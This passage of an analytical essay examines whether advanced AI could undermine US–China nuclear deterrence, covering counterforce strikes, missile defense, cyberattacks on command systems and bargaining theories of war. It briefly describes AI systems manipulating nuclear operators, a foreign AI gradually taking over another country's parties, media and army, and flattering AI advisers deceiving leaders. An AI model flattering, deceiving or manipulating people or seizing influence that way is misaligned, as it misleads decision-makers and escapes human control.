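Amodei also mentions that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or help to disable the satellites that detect launches. Losing those satellites would be worst for a country that planned to fire its missiles before the enemy's arrived, an option China appears to be developing. China had about five warning satellites by early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes and launched immediately instead of evacuating.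 A submarine crew doesn't need early warning because it can retaliate long after an attack.

### Shooting down what survives

A missile from China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and travels at around 20 times the speed of sound. The defender has to detect it, predict its path, distinguish the warhead from decoys and hit it. According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a personal blog post by pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success.

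If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, it would stop that warhead about 96 percent of the time. It would have enough interceptors for 11 warheads and would stop all 11 about 63 percent of the time, but this defense would be useless against several hundred. If a disarming strike had already destroyed nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons and only five warheads were on their way, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each and stop all five about 99 percent of the time. So a missile defense that can't stop a full attack might still tempt a government to strike first.

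The 99 percent figure is too optimistic because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. A decoy good enough to fool one interceptor would probably fool all eight, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. The other side could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state might smuggle a bomb into a port.

AI could improve the software that tracks missiles and distinguishes warheads from decoys, but it would need good data on the decoys, which the other side will try to hide or falsify. Building the interceptors would also take years. Winter-Levy cites a possible American program costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. pimpale thinks AI could reduce costs enough to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit within a normal superpower defense budget. A project that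 size would be hard to hide from China, although the United States might disguise it as a civilian one, such as a network of data centers in space.

### Why shared failures matter most

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 percent, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 percent.

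Now add a 10 percent chance that a single cyberattack disables every launcher. Let q be the chance of this shared failure, p the chance of destroying each launcher separately, and N the number of launchers. The chance of no retaliation is

q + (1 − q) × p^N.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Chance of no retaliation, without the cyberattack | Chance of no retaliation, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
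| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | less than 0.001% | 10% |
| 300 | 99% | 5% | 14% |

More launchers shrink only the second part of the formula, so the chance of no retaliation can't fall below 10 percent however many launchers the country builds. Without a flaw that affects the whole force, the attacker would need a 97.7 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, or 99.2 percent for each of 300, to have a 10 percent chance of preventing retaliation.

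Besides hacking, shared failures can come from an enemy's sensors or from a country's own corruption. A sensor that could find one Columbia-class submarine could probably find all twelve. In early 2024, news outlets reported an American intelligence finding that corruption had left China with silo lids that didn't work properly. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, and Kristensen and colleagues think workers were probably repairing the lids.

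The best protection is to vary the command systems and the means of retaliation. If half of the launchers used a separate command system, and each system had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be only 1 percent. Generous and colleagues similarly argue for preparing many means of retaliation, including weapons that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They admit that this could start an arms race. Variety would also help less if one AI model could break into both command systems.

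The 10 percent figure is invented, and a chance of success that low should deter almost any attacker. The danger would be much greater if an attacker had secret access to the defender's command system and believed its chance of success was close to 100 percent, while the defender still felt safe.

### How much retaliation is enough?

Most academic experts on nuclear strategy think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. If the United States destroyed 90 percent of the roughly 400 warheads that China may have assigned to its long-range missiles, the remaining 40 or so could still devastate the United States. The US government has instead long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing 20, so being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile. If leaders believe this, AI could weaken deterrence long before it made it possible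 to destroy every weapon in one strike.

pimpale's post makes the case that a strike could succeed. It draws on the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who described in 2006 how a country might carry out a disarming strike, although pimpale thinks they made several optimistic assumptions. The post is set in the mid-2030s, when either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. The best time to attack would be in peacetime, when most weapons are in known places. Missile trucks are in their garrisons, bombers are at their airfields, and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. Missile defense would deal with whatever survived. pimpale estimates that a country could prepare all this within two to five years of gaining a large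 enough lead.

In that time, a defender can send its trucks out of their garrisons and more of its existing submarines to sea, though it can't build a new class of submarines. The plan depends on catching the trucks in garrison and the submarines in port. Kristensen and colleagues also think that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to put warheads on its missiles. A surprise attack works best when the defender isn't alarmed, but the attacker would have to spend years building satellites and interceptors without alarming it.

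Leaders might hesitate to attack even if the plan looked sound. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Nobody could rehearse the attack, and the system might have mistaken decoys for launchers. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and chose not to start a preventive war. It also didn't attack later in the Cold War, when, according to pimpale, it could track almost all Soviet missile submarines and a secret 1983 study suggested that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

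With today's technology, then, both countries can almost certainly retaliate, and an attacker would need several breakthroughs at once to prevent this. That is less reassuring over a decade or more, since a country of geniuses is supposed to produce breakthroughs quickly. The two most likely weak points are command systems, which could be attacked with little new hardware, and China's peacetime forces, which have few warheads on missiles. China can fix the second by keeping more weapons ready to fire, but that would raise the risk of an accident.

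### Conquest without a nuclear attack

Secure nuclear weapons don't protect everything a country cares about. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Ukraine's defeat would not have threatened the survival of the United States, so a threat of nuclear war over it would not have been believable. Goldstein and Salib expect the same of AI-enabled wars over third countries. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

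Amodei imagines swarms of millions or even billions of armed drones that could defeat any army. If a drone army invaded China to overthrow its government and was winning, the attacker could not sensibly rely on China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese officials have privately said that China might use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck its nuclear forces. The Pentagon also believes China would consider using them first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule.

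A nuclear response would probably still be suicidal, since the invader would have nuclear weapons too. Threatening one might work anyway, because the invader couldn't be sure that a collapsing government would stay calm. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on willingness to take risks, and people defending their own country usually care more than invaders do. Better AI would not necessarily change this. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has had limited success in forcing Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital.

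Amodei's other possibility is harder to deter. He suggests that a country might take over another using only AI surveillance and propaganda, without ever creating a clear moment when a nuclear response seemed appropriate. For example, a foreign AI system might gain influence over one political party, then the news, then army appointments. By the end, the people with authority to launch nuclear weapons might side with the foreign country.

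There is little evidence that this would work against a major power. As Winter-Levy notes, states have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with information operations, cyberattacks and sanctions. A slow takeover would also give the target time to shut down networks, arrest people and ban foreign AI systems, and China already controls its media tightly. But if it did work, even a perfectly secure nuclear force would be no protection, and the target would have to rely on counterintelligence, courts, journalists and its own trustworthy AI systems.

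### Signs that deterrence is eroding

Some preparations for a disarming strike would be hard to hide, including large numbers of underwater sensors, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and regular patrols by missile submarines unusually close to the other side's coast. A country would have good reason to worry if its rival made all of these preparations, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Confirmation that a magnetic sensor could detect submarines at long range without extreme cooling would be a serious warning even before anyone deployed the sensor.

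Software leaves fewer traces. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could use AI to get much more from intelligence it already collects, and other countries might not know. The first public sign could be that the side that feels threatened puts warheads on missiles in peacetime, keeps more missile trucks on the move, or gives more officers the authority to launch. China has already taken some steps in this direction with its new silos, warning satellites and rapid-launch drills. But the United States and Russia have kept missiles ready to launch on warning for decades, so China may be copying them. A sudden change soon after an AI breakthrough would be stronger evidence of a reaction to AI than a gradual buildup.

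The best evidence would come from each government's tests on its own forces. A navy could have its best AI models search for its own submarines, and a command staff could have them attack an accurate copy of its network. If the models started finding several submarines at once, or one flaw disabled systems that were supposed to be independent, deterrence would be weakening regardless of how many warheads each side had. Governments would almost certainly keep such results secret. Outsiders also have less information than before, because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

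## Would the two sides agree about who would win?

If governments keep such test results secret, each will know things about its own forces that the other can only guess at. Amodei's second warning to Patel was about such guesses. He went from describing uncertainty about who would win to describing two governments that are each 90 percent confident they would. "They can't both be right, but they can both think that," he said.

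### Uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose both governments think each side would have an even chance of winning a war. Neither knows who would win, but they agree about the odds. Those odds are a poor reason to start a war, because each side would be as likely to lose as to win and would suffer damage from the fighting either way.

Now suppose each side is 90 percent sure it would win. Their estimates add up to 180 percent, but their true chances can't add up to more than 100. Each may then expect to get more from war than from any deal the other would accept. This is called mutual optimism, and it is the more serious half of Amodei's answer. Uncertainty about which AI would win matters mainly because it makes mutual optimism possible.

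Until recently, scholars agreed that two states were more inclined to fight when they were evenly matched and had little idea who would win. Chicago Policy Review's *Robert Schub* describes that consensus and introduces newer research under the heading "Unlikely War Onset Under Uncertainty". An even match may still be dangerous for another reason, which is that a little wishful thinking on each side is enough for both to believe their chance of winning is above 50 percent. When one country is obviously stronger, the weaker one will struggle to convince itself that it would win.

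The idea that mutual optimism causes war is usually credited to the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Blainey thought such disagreements were mostly irrational, and blamed them on nationalism, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men.

### When both sides would rather settle

Even a disagreement about which side is stronger doesn't fully explain a war. Fighting harms both sides, so both governments would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the war would decide. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments sometimes fail to reach such agreements.

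In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. With an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each of them, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better than a fight. But if each is certain of winning, fighting seems to be worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

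Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how confident each side is. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth $40 to each, and many splits would still satisfy both. At 70 percent, fighting is worth $50 to each, so only an equal split would satisfy both. At 90 percent, each wants at least $70, so no split can satisfy both.

The same reasoning works for countries. Let the stake be worth 1. Country A thinks it would win with probability p(A) and expects the war to cost it c(A), measured as a share of the stake. War is then worth p(A) − c(A) to A, and A will refuse any settlement that gives it less. Country B will refuse anything less than p(B) − c(B). Both can be satisfied only if these two minimums add up to no more than 1, which means that

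p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ c(A) + c(B).

The left side is the amount by which the two countries' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, and the right side is the total cost they expect from fighting. The bargaining range, which is the set of settlements both prefer to fighting, shrinks as the countries become more optimistic and widens as the expected cost rises. If both put their chances at 50 percent, the left side is zero, so any expected cost leaves room for a deal.

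The left side also can't exceed 1, because neither country can be more than 100 percent sure of winning. If the total harm the two countries expect from a war is at least as great as the value of the whole stake, a settlement exists no matter how optimistic they are.

This assumes that they can divide the stake. Fearon thinks they usually can, because governments can add money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, for example, and mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery instead of going to war. He admits that nationalism has made territory harder to trade than it was in the age of princes. Taiwan may be an example, since neither Beijing nor Taipei could easily accept payment to give up its claim to govern the island. If so, war could be possible even when the formula leaves a wide bargaining range.

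### Adding nuclear retaliation

If each side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, the two estimates add up to 1.8, which is 0.8 too high. Peace then requires the two sides' expected losses from war to total at least 0.8 of the stake. Many wars might cause smaller losses than that, but nuclear retaliation would cause far larger ones. If retaliation would cause a country losses of 50 times the stake, and we ignore all other losses, each side's expected loss is 50 times the probability it gives to suffering retaliation.

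| Chance each side gives to suffering retaliation | Expected cost to each side | Total expected cost | Can a settlement satisfy both at 90 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 | Only just |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | Yes |

Optimism would rule out a settlement only if both governments were more than 99 percent sure of escaping retaliation. No attacker could justify that much confidence with today's technology, but leaders' confidence could rule out a settlement even if it were unjustified.

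The table's second row also combines two beliefs that are hard to defend together, that a government is 90 percent sure of winning and 99.5 percent sure of escaping retaliation. If the fight between the AIs decides whether the other side's missiles can launch, a 10 percent chance of losing that fight is roughly a 10 percent chance of retaliation. Each side's expected loss is then 5 times the stake, and both would much rather settle.

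To find out how confident they would have to be, let p be each side's estimate of its chance of winning the AI fight, and assume that it suffers retaliation whenever it loses. A settlement exists if

2p − 1 ≤ 100 × (1 − p).

This holds until p reaches about 99 percent. So two governments that were each 90 percent confident, as in Amodei's example, would still have a very strong reason to avoid war.

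The result depends on the figure of 50. Leaders fighting for their own survival would have less to lose from retaliation, because they expect to be overthrown anyway. If the harm to them from retaliation were only 5 times the stake, the limit would fall to about 92 percent, which is uncomfortably close to Amodei's number.

A limited war is more worrying. Suppose the United States and China were considering a naval war over Taiwan, each 90 percent sure of winning and each expecting conventional losses worth 0.3 of the stake. Their combined expected losses are 0.6, less than 0.8, so no deal satisfies both. Now suppose each also sees a 1 percent chance of the war ending in a nuclear attack on its own cities. The total rises to 1.6, so the fear of escalation makes a settlement possible again. If leaders came to believe that AI let them control escalation, they could lose that fear even if neither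 side had weakened the other's nuclear forces.

### Disagreeing about the deterrent

Governments could also disagree about whether retaliation would work, the danger Amodei raises in his footnote on the nuclear deterrent. Suppose American leaders secretly believe that a cyberattack would stop China's missiles from launching. They are 90 percent sure of winning and expect a war to do them damage worth only 10 percent of the stake, so they want at least 80 percent of it. Chinese leaders think their missiles would launch. Because no sane government would accept retaliation worth 50 times the stake, they conclude that the Americans must be bluffing and offer nothing.

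By the formula, a settlement exists, because China would rather give up most of the stake than fight a nuclear war. But Chinese leaders won't offer that much unless they believe the United States is prepared to attack, and the Americans can't prove this without revealing the flaw, which China would then repair. The same could happen with the two countries reversed.

A bargaining range is therefore not enough for peace, because governments also have to find a deal inside it. Finding one is harder when their estimates depend on secret information.

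### Why they don't compare notes

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win. Leaders may be biased, as Blainey thought. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Or each government may know things the other doesn't.

He thinks only the last reason can explain a disagreement between perfectly rational leaders, because two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. Even then, each leader knows the other side has secrets, so each should distrust their own estimate. If they shared what they knew, they would agree on the odds and see which settlements were better than war. We therefore still need to explain why they don't share it.

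One reason is that governments benefit from exaggerating. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect, because Germany's leaders knew Russia would say the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

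Governments can make a threat more believable by doing something expensive or risky that a bluffing government would be less willing to do, such as mobilizing troops. But mobilization can also bring war closer, so an attempt to correct a misunderstanding may start the war it was meant to prevent.

Another reason is that a country can lose an advantage by revealing it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reforms had improved its own relatively untested army. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and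 Manchuria because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack.

Before Japan attacked and defeated Russia, it would have gained from convincing Russia that it was strong. But Japan's even odds of winning depended on striking quickly, and explaining in detail why the attack would succeed would have helped Russia prepare for it.

Two governments that agree about their relative military strength could still go to war if one misjudges how much the other cares about the dispute. Fearon lists several wars that people have blamed on such mistakes, including the Korean War, in which the United States misjudged China's willingness to defend North Korea. Washington and Beijing could agree on whose AI was better and still make this mistake about Taiwan.

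### Shouldn't confidence be a warning?

If both governments are 90 percent sure of winning, each can see that the other is willing to fight, and that ought to worry it. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (American Journal of Political Science, 2020) describes this as a puzzle, because if a country attacks only when it has favorable information, its eagerness should make its enemy less eager.

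*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) addresses this puzzle with a proof and begins with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. They then decide at the same time whether to bet that theirs is higher. The bet goes ahead only if both agree. The winner then gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and each also loses a small amount for playing.

A naive player would bet on a 4, 5 or 6, since those numbers win more often than they lose. But Alice can work out that Bob won't agree to play if he has a 3 or less. If she has a 4 and Bob agrees, the best she can hope for is a tie, so she should refuse. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s, and then a 5 can't win either. Two players who bet only with a 6 would always tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither should ever play, even with a 6.

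In the proof, secret information about troops or allies replaces the dice. War happens only if both sides choose it, either side can choose a settlement instead, and both know when war is about to begin. Under those conditions, mutual optimism never leads rational leaders who start from the same assumptions to fight. This remains true even if leaders are irrational enough to ignore bad news or miss what the absence of a signal implies.

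In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar reply that this proof unrealistically lets each side impose peace on an enemy that would rather fight. In their more ordinary bargaining model, one country makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war.

In an invented example, a country is dividing a stake with a rival that would win a war with probability 80 percent if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. War would leave each side worse off by 0.1 of the stake, whoever won, so a strong rival will accept 0.7 and a weak one will accept 0.2. The country doesn't know which kind of rival it faces and thinks each is equally likely. If it offers 0.7, it has peace and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.2, it has an even chance of keeping 0.8 or fighting a war worth 0.1 to it. The low offer is worth 0.45 on average, so the country makes it, and war follows if the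 rival is strong.

In this model, war happens only when both sides are optimistic, because a pessimistic country makes the generous offer and a weak rival accepts any offer. But a country can qualify as optimistic here even when it thinks it would probably lose. With these numbers, it gambles on a less generous offer unless it is more than about 71 percent sure that its rival is strong, and at 70 percent it would put its own chance of winning at only 35 percent. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, likewise argue that when either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism without war.

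Fey and Ramsay had also raised a practical objection to models like this one. When the rival rejects the low offer, the first country learns that the rival is strong. The first country would now rather make a better offer than fight, and it fights only because the model doesn't allow another offer. In a real crisis that lasts for weeks, governments can make more offers.

The dice reasoning works when leaders have time to notice that the other side isn't backing down, ask what it might know, and change their minds. This seems to be the crux for AI, because a disarming attack works best without that warning. The victim might learn how confident its enemy was only when the attack began, when it was too late to settle. Such a war might not count as mutual optimism by Fey and Ramsay's definition, since only one side chose it, but it would arise from the same secrets.

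The proof also requires both sides to start from the same assumptions before they learn any secrets. Fey and Ramsay accept that war can become possible if those assumptions differ. Governments can draw on a century of battles to judge tanks, but they have no comparable record for AI, so the two sides might start with quite different ideas about what it can do.

### How well does the theory fit the evidence?

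The idea that mutual optimism causes war is hard to test because researchers usually can't find out what both governments believed beforehand. Historians can reconstruct a case such as the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, but they tend to study the crises that ended in war. If both sides are often optimistic and then back down, studying only wars will make optimism look more dangerous than it is.

Laboratory games avoid this problem because researchers can ask players what they expect before anyone attacks. Dominic Johnson and colleagues did this in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Players were overconfident about how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. This supports Blainey's view that bias is part of the problem. It is weaker evidence about a government with a large staff whose job is to find mistakes in its plans, and weaker still about a war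 that could destroy the country that starts it.

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied secret alliances as a source of hidden strength. A country with a secret ally is stronger than it appears, so its opponent will probably demand too much. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent expects, and concluded that mutual optimism is a significant cause of conflict. Secret alliances are the closer parallel to AI because the optimism comes from information that one side really has.

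The comparison is imperfect because a secret ally is useful in almost any war, whereas a secret cyber weapon might work once or not at all. These findings also concern war in general, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that nuclear powers need to be far more confident of winning than other countries before optimism can rule out a deal. The evidence makes it plausible that hidden AI strength would cause more crises and perhaps more limited wars, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that two nuclear powers would each gamble on a disarming strike.

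### How AI could widen the disagreement

Two countries of geniuses have never fought each other, so each government would know how its own AI had performed in exercises but would have to estimate how good the other side's was and how the two would compare in a war. Japan was in a similar position before it went to war with Russia in 1904, but its military reforms had taken a decade. An AI system could change a force's strength in months while its ships and missiles looked the same.

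Secrecy is a bigger problem. A country can display its nuclear missiles without weakening them, but if it shows a rival a flaw in the rival's network, the rival will fix it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this makes cyber operations against nuclear command systems especially dangerous. Nuclear weapons help to prevent war because everyone knows about them, while cyber weapons have to stay secret to work. Green and Long study the wider dilemma in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). A government can't use a hidden capability to make an opponent back down, but it may lose the capability by revealing it.

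This could produce Amodei's two 90 percents even if both sides reason well. Suppose the United States and China have each broken into the other's command network, and each knows only about its own success. Both conclude from true information that they have a large advantage. Neither can correct the other's mistake without revealing its own break-in and losing that access.

A careful analyst in Beijing would apply the dice reasoning and suspect that if China had found a way in, the United States probably had too. That should make China less confident. But it would make China more cautious only if waiting seemed safe, and China might become more afraid of waiting, since the United States could use its break-in first.

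AI advisers could add to the problem. Amodei lists flattery and deception among the behaviors developers have already seen in AI models. A leader surrounded by Blainey's human yes-men could at least ask someone from a rival department. If every department used copies of the same flattering model, the copies might all agree that the plan would work, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

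Disagreement about who would win would also affect the negotiation over rules for AI. Amodei wants democracies to have the stronger position in this negotiation, which he expects to come once AI gives one side a large military advantage. But an advantage helps in a negotiation only if the other side knows about it. If Washington believed it was far ahead and Beijing believed the two were about equal, Washington might make demands that seemed moderate to Americans and outrageous to the Chinese. An advantage made up mostly of secret capabilities could be particularly bad, because it would raise American expectations without lowering Chinese ones.

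### What could narrow it

Public tests give both governments some of the same information. Anyone can read the AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a government can run its own tests on any model a foreign company sells or publishes. If testers ran the same tests on the leading models from both countries, neither government could easily believe it was years ahead when it was only months ahead.

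But a government might keep its best model secret, or fine-tune a public one for military use. Tests also tend to measure the model alone. They can show that one model finds more software flaws than another, but not which flaws a military has already found or whether its commanders would trust the model in a crisis.

Computing power is easier to see. Large data centers need a lot of land, electricity and cooling, so satellites can find many of them. They are also too expensive to build as a bluff, which makes them more convincing than official claims. Analysts could use the number and type of chips inside to estimate roughly how many copies of a model a country could run. They couldn't tell from outside whether those copies were designing medicines or planning attacks, but inspectors inside the data centers might be able to.

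Better forecasting would help with disagreement that comes from complexity. An AI system could simulate a naval war thousands of times, look for the assumptions that mattered most, and warn its government when a plan relied on luck. Given the same facts, two good systems should produce more similar forecasts than two groups of human analysts would. They might also be better at the dice reasoning. A leader who sees that the enemy isn't afraid may conclude that the enemy is stupid, while a good forecaster would treat the lack of fear as evidence that the enemy knows something.

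However, no forecaster can account for the details of a secret it has never seen. It can only allow for the possibility that one exists. A model's estimate that there was a 15 percent chance of some unknown Chinese countermeasure would be useful to a president, who would nonetheless have no way to check it. If a small change in that estimate would change whether an attack looked worthwhile, the sensible conclusion would be that nobody knew enough to attack.

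Espionage might reduce the number of secrets. Amodei suggested to Patel that once AI reached some level, a country might be able to read every computer system unless the other side had an equivalent defense. If both countries could read each other's plans, they would have much less reason to disagree about who would win. If only one could, the result might resemble 1904, when superior intelligence gave Japan an accurate picture of the war while Russia remained as overconfident as before. Better spying can therefore make disagreement worse, at least until the other side catches up or finds out that its plans are being read.

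Governments could probably use chips, electricity and public test scores to predict the winner of a long war much better than the outcome of a surprise attack. In a long war, the country with more resources could keep designing and building better weapons. A surprise attack might succeed or fail because of one flaw that only a few people or AI systems had found.

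## What if the balance shifts quickly?

Two governments could have the same information and agree on who would win a war, yet still fight if they expected the odds to change soon. A government that expects to be much weaker next year may attack this year, even though both sides would do better with a settlement, because its rival can't credibly promise not to use its greater strength later. This is a commitment problem, and an attack launched for this reason is a preventive attack.

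Fearon described the problem in the same 1995 article that explained why governments hide their strength. He pointed out that the declining government may fear the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, published in 2006, the political scientist Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem, because the rising government can't offer enough today to make up for what the declining one is about to lose.

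### How a shift can cause a war

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute something that yields an income of 1 a year. Both value next year's income at 0.9 times the same income today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 1. War now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to A.

If A's chance will fall to 30 percent next year and stay there, a war next year will be worth only 2 to it, and B will have no reason to give it more than that. The most B can offer this year is the whole year's income. Peace is then worth at most

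1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8,

so A attacks.

B would like to prevent this, because war now is worth only 3 to it. It could promise A a share worth 4.5 from next year on, which would make peace worth 5.05 to A and 4.95 to B. Both would prefer that to war, but A knows it will have no way to enforce the promise next year. If A's chance were going to fall only to 55 percent, A wouldn't need a promise, because war next year would still be worth 4.5 to it. B would have to give it that much, so A would choose peace.

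In this example, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 54.4 percent within a year. That chance could drop from 60 percent to 30 without a war if it fell five points a year for six years.

The cost of fighting matters as much as the speed of the shift.

| A's chance of winning next year | Cost of war to A | Value of attacking now | Value of peace, with B's best offer | Does A attack? |
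|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 5 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 55% | 1 | 5 | 5.05 | No |
| 30% | 50 | −44 | 1 | No |
| 55% | 50 | −44 | 1 | No |

In this example, A has no reason to launch a preventive attack if its expected losses from war are at least 5, half the value of the stake, however far its chances of winning fall. B can then use this year's income alone to give A as much as it would gain by attacking. If A would lose 1 from fighting and another 50 from nuclear retaliation, an 8 percent chance of retaliation is enough to keep the peace, because it raises A's expected losses to 5.

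All this assumes that the most A can lose in peacetime is what the two countries are arguing about. Suppose instead that A's leaders believe B, once dominant, would destroy their state next year, and that this would be as bad as a nuclear war. Peace is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 50, or −44, the same as attacking at a cost of 50. (Even this overstates the value of attacking, because A would probably suffer the same fate if it lost.) So nuclear weapons prevent this kind of war only as long as leaders think they could tolerate coming second.

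### AI and the "critical window"

AI could shift the balance unusually fast because AI systems help to build their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how better AI software, better chips and faster chip production might each speed up the others. It cites an estimate that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. A modest lead would then matter much more. At ten times today's speed, a country six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's speed, even though its rival would reach the same point only six months later.

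Amodei told Patel that he expects the models to keep improving along the same exponential, but he expects countries to pass important points at different times. He said there might be one critical moment, a few, or a "critical window" in which AI gives one country or coalition a large advantage in national security. He doesn't think the leader should then take control of the world, and he notes that "the other side is always catching up".

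Such a window could give both countries a reason to attack preventively, though at different times. The country that is behind might attack before the window opens because it expects its chances to get worse, while the country that is ahead might attack once it is open because it expects the other to catch up.

The negotiation over rules for AI, in which Amodei wants democracies to have the stronger position, has the same problem. Once the weaker country has caught up, it can reject whatever it signed during the window. The leader would therefore want terms that are hard to reverse, such as permanent limits on chips, and the weaker country would resist those terms most. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would address the problem. But a government that controlled the AI could presumably reprogram it, so each side would need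 a way to stop the other from doing so.

### Reasons to expect a slower shift

A breakthrough in a data center doesn't immediately change who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and that the other side can take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Amodei partly agrees. He told Patel that the models' capabilities are growing on a fast exponential, and that adoption follows later on a fast exponential of its own.

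Rivals would also have time to react. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that if superintelligence took months to years to develop, China would probably notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise, though progress so far has been fairly steady. Having time to respond isn't always reassuring, because China could use it to protect its missiles and computer networks or to attack before the American project was finished.

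Competitors may also erase a lead quickly by copying it. Some of the analysts that Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. An American company could spend a year developing a method that a Chinese spy then copies in an afternoon. That would give the country behind less reason to panic, but it would also leave its rival less time to use the advantage.

Whether that shorter window is dangerous depends on how long it takes to turn AI into military power. If a rival can copy the leader's AI in six months but a useful weapon takes five years to build, the lead will be gone before anyone can use it in a war. Underwater sensors and missile interceptors fit this pattern. Cyber weapons may not, since a country could design one, make copies of it and use it without building a factory. So a sudden shift in the balance is most likely to come from software, where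 each side also has the most trouble measuring the other's strength.

### What states did when the balance was about to shift

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the only atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. President Truman didn't start a preventive war, even though the conditions for one looked ideal. The theory can explain this, but only because war seemed likely to bring heavy losses and an uncertain outcome. As late as 1947, the United States had a few dozen bombs at most, and the Soviet army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe.

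American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. After the test, some American officers openly favored a preventive war, but NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper prepared for Truman, rejected the idea. It argued that a surprise attack probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that many Americans would find one morally repugnant. Powell's model leaves out moral objections, which might restrain some governments but not others.

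The Soviet Union faced a similar choice about China in 1969. China had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and still had a small, vulnerable arsenal. In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August, a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Americans made clear they would disapprove. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two countries began border talks in October.

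Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking or were trying to frighten China into negotiating. But Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October and put their armed forces on alert. A rumor that the United States might bomb Chinese data centers, or that China might bomb American ones, could have a similar effect.

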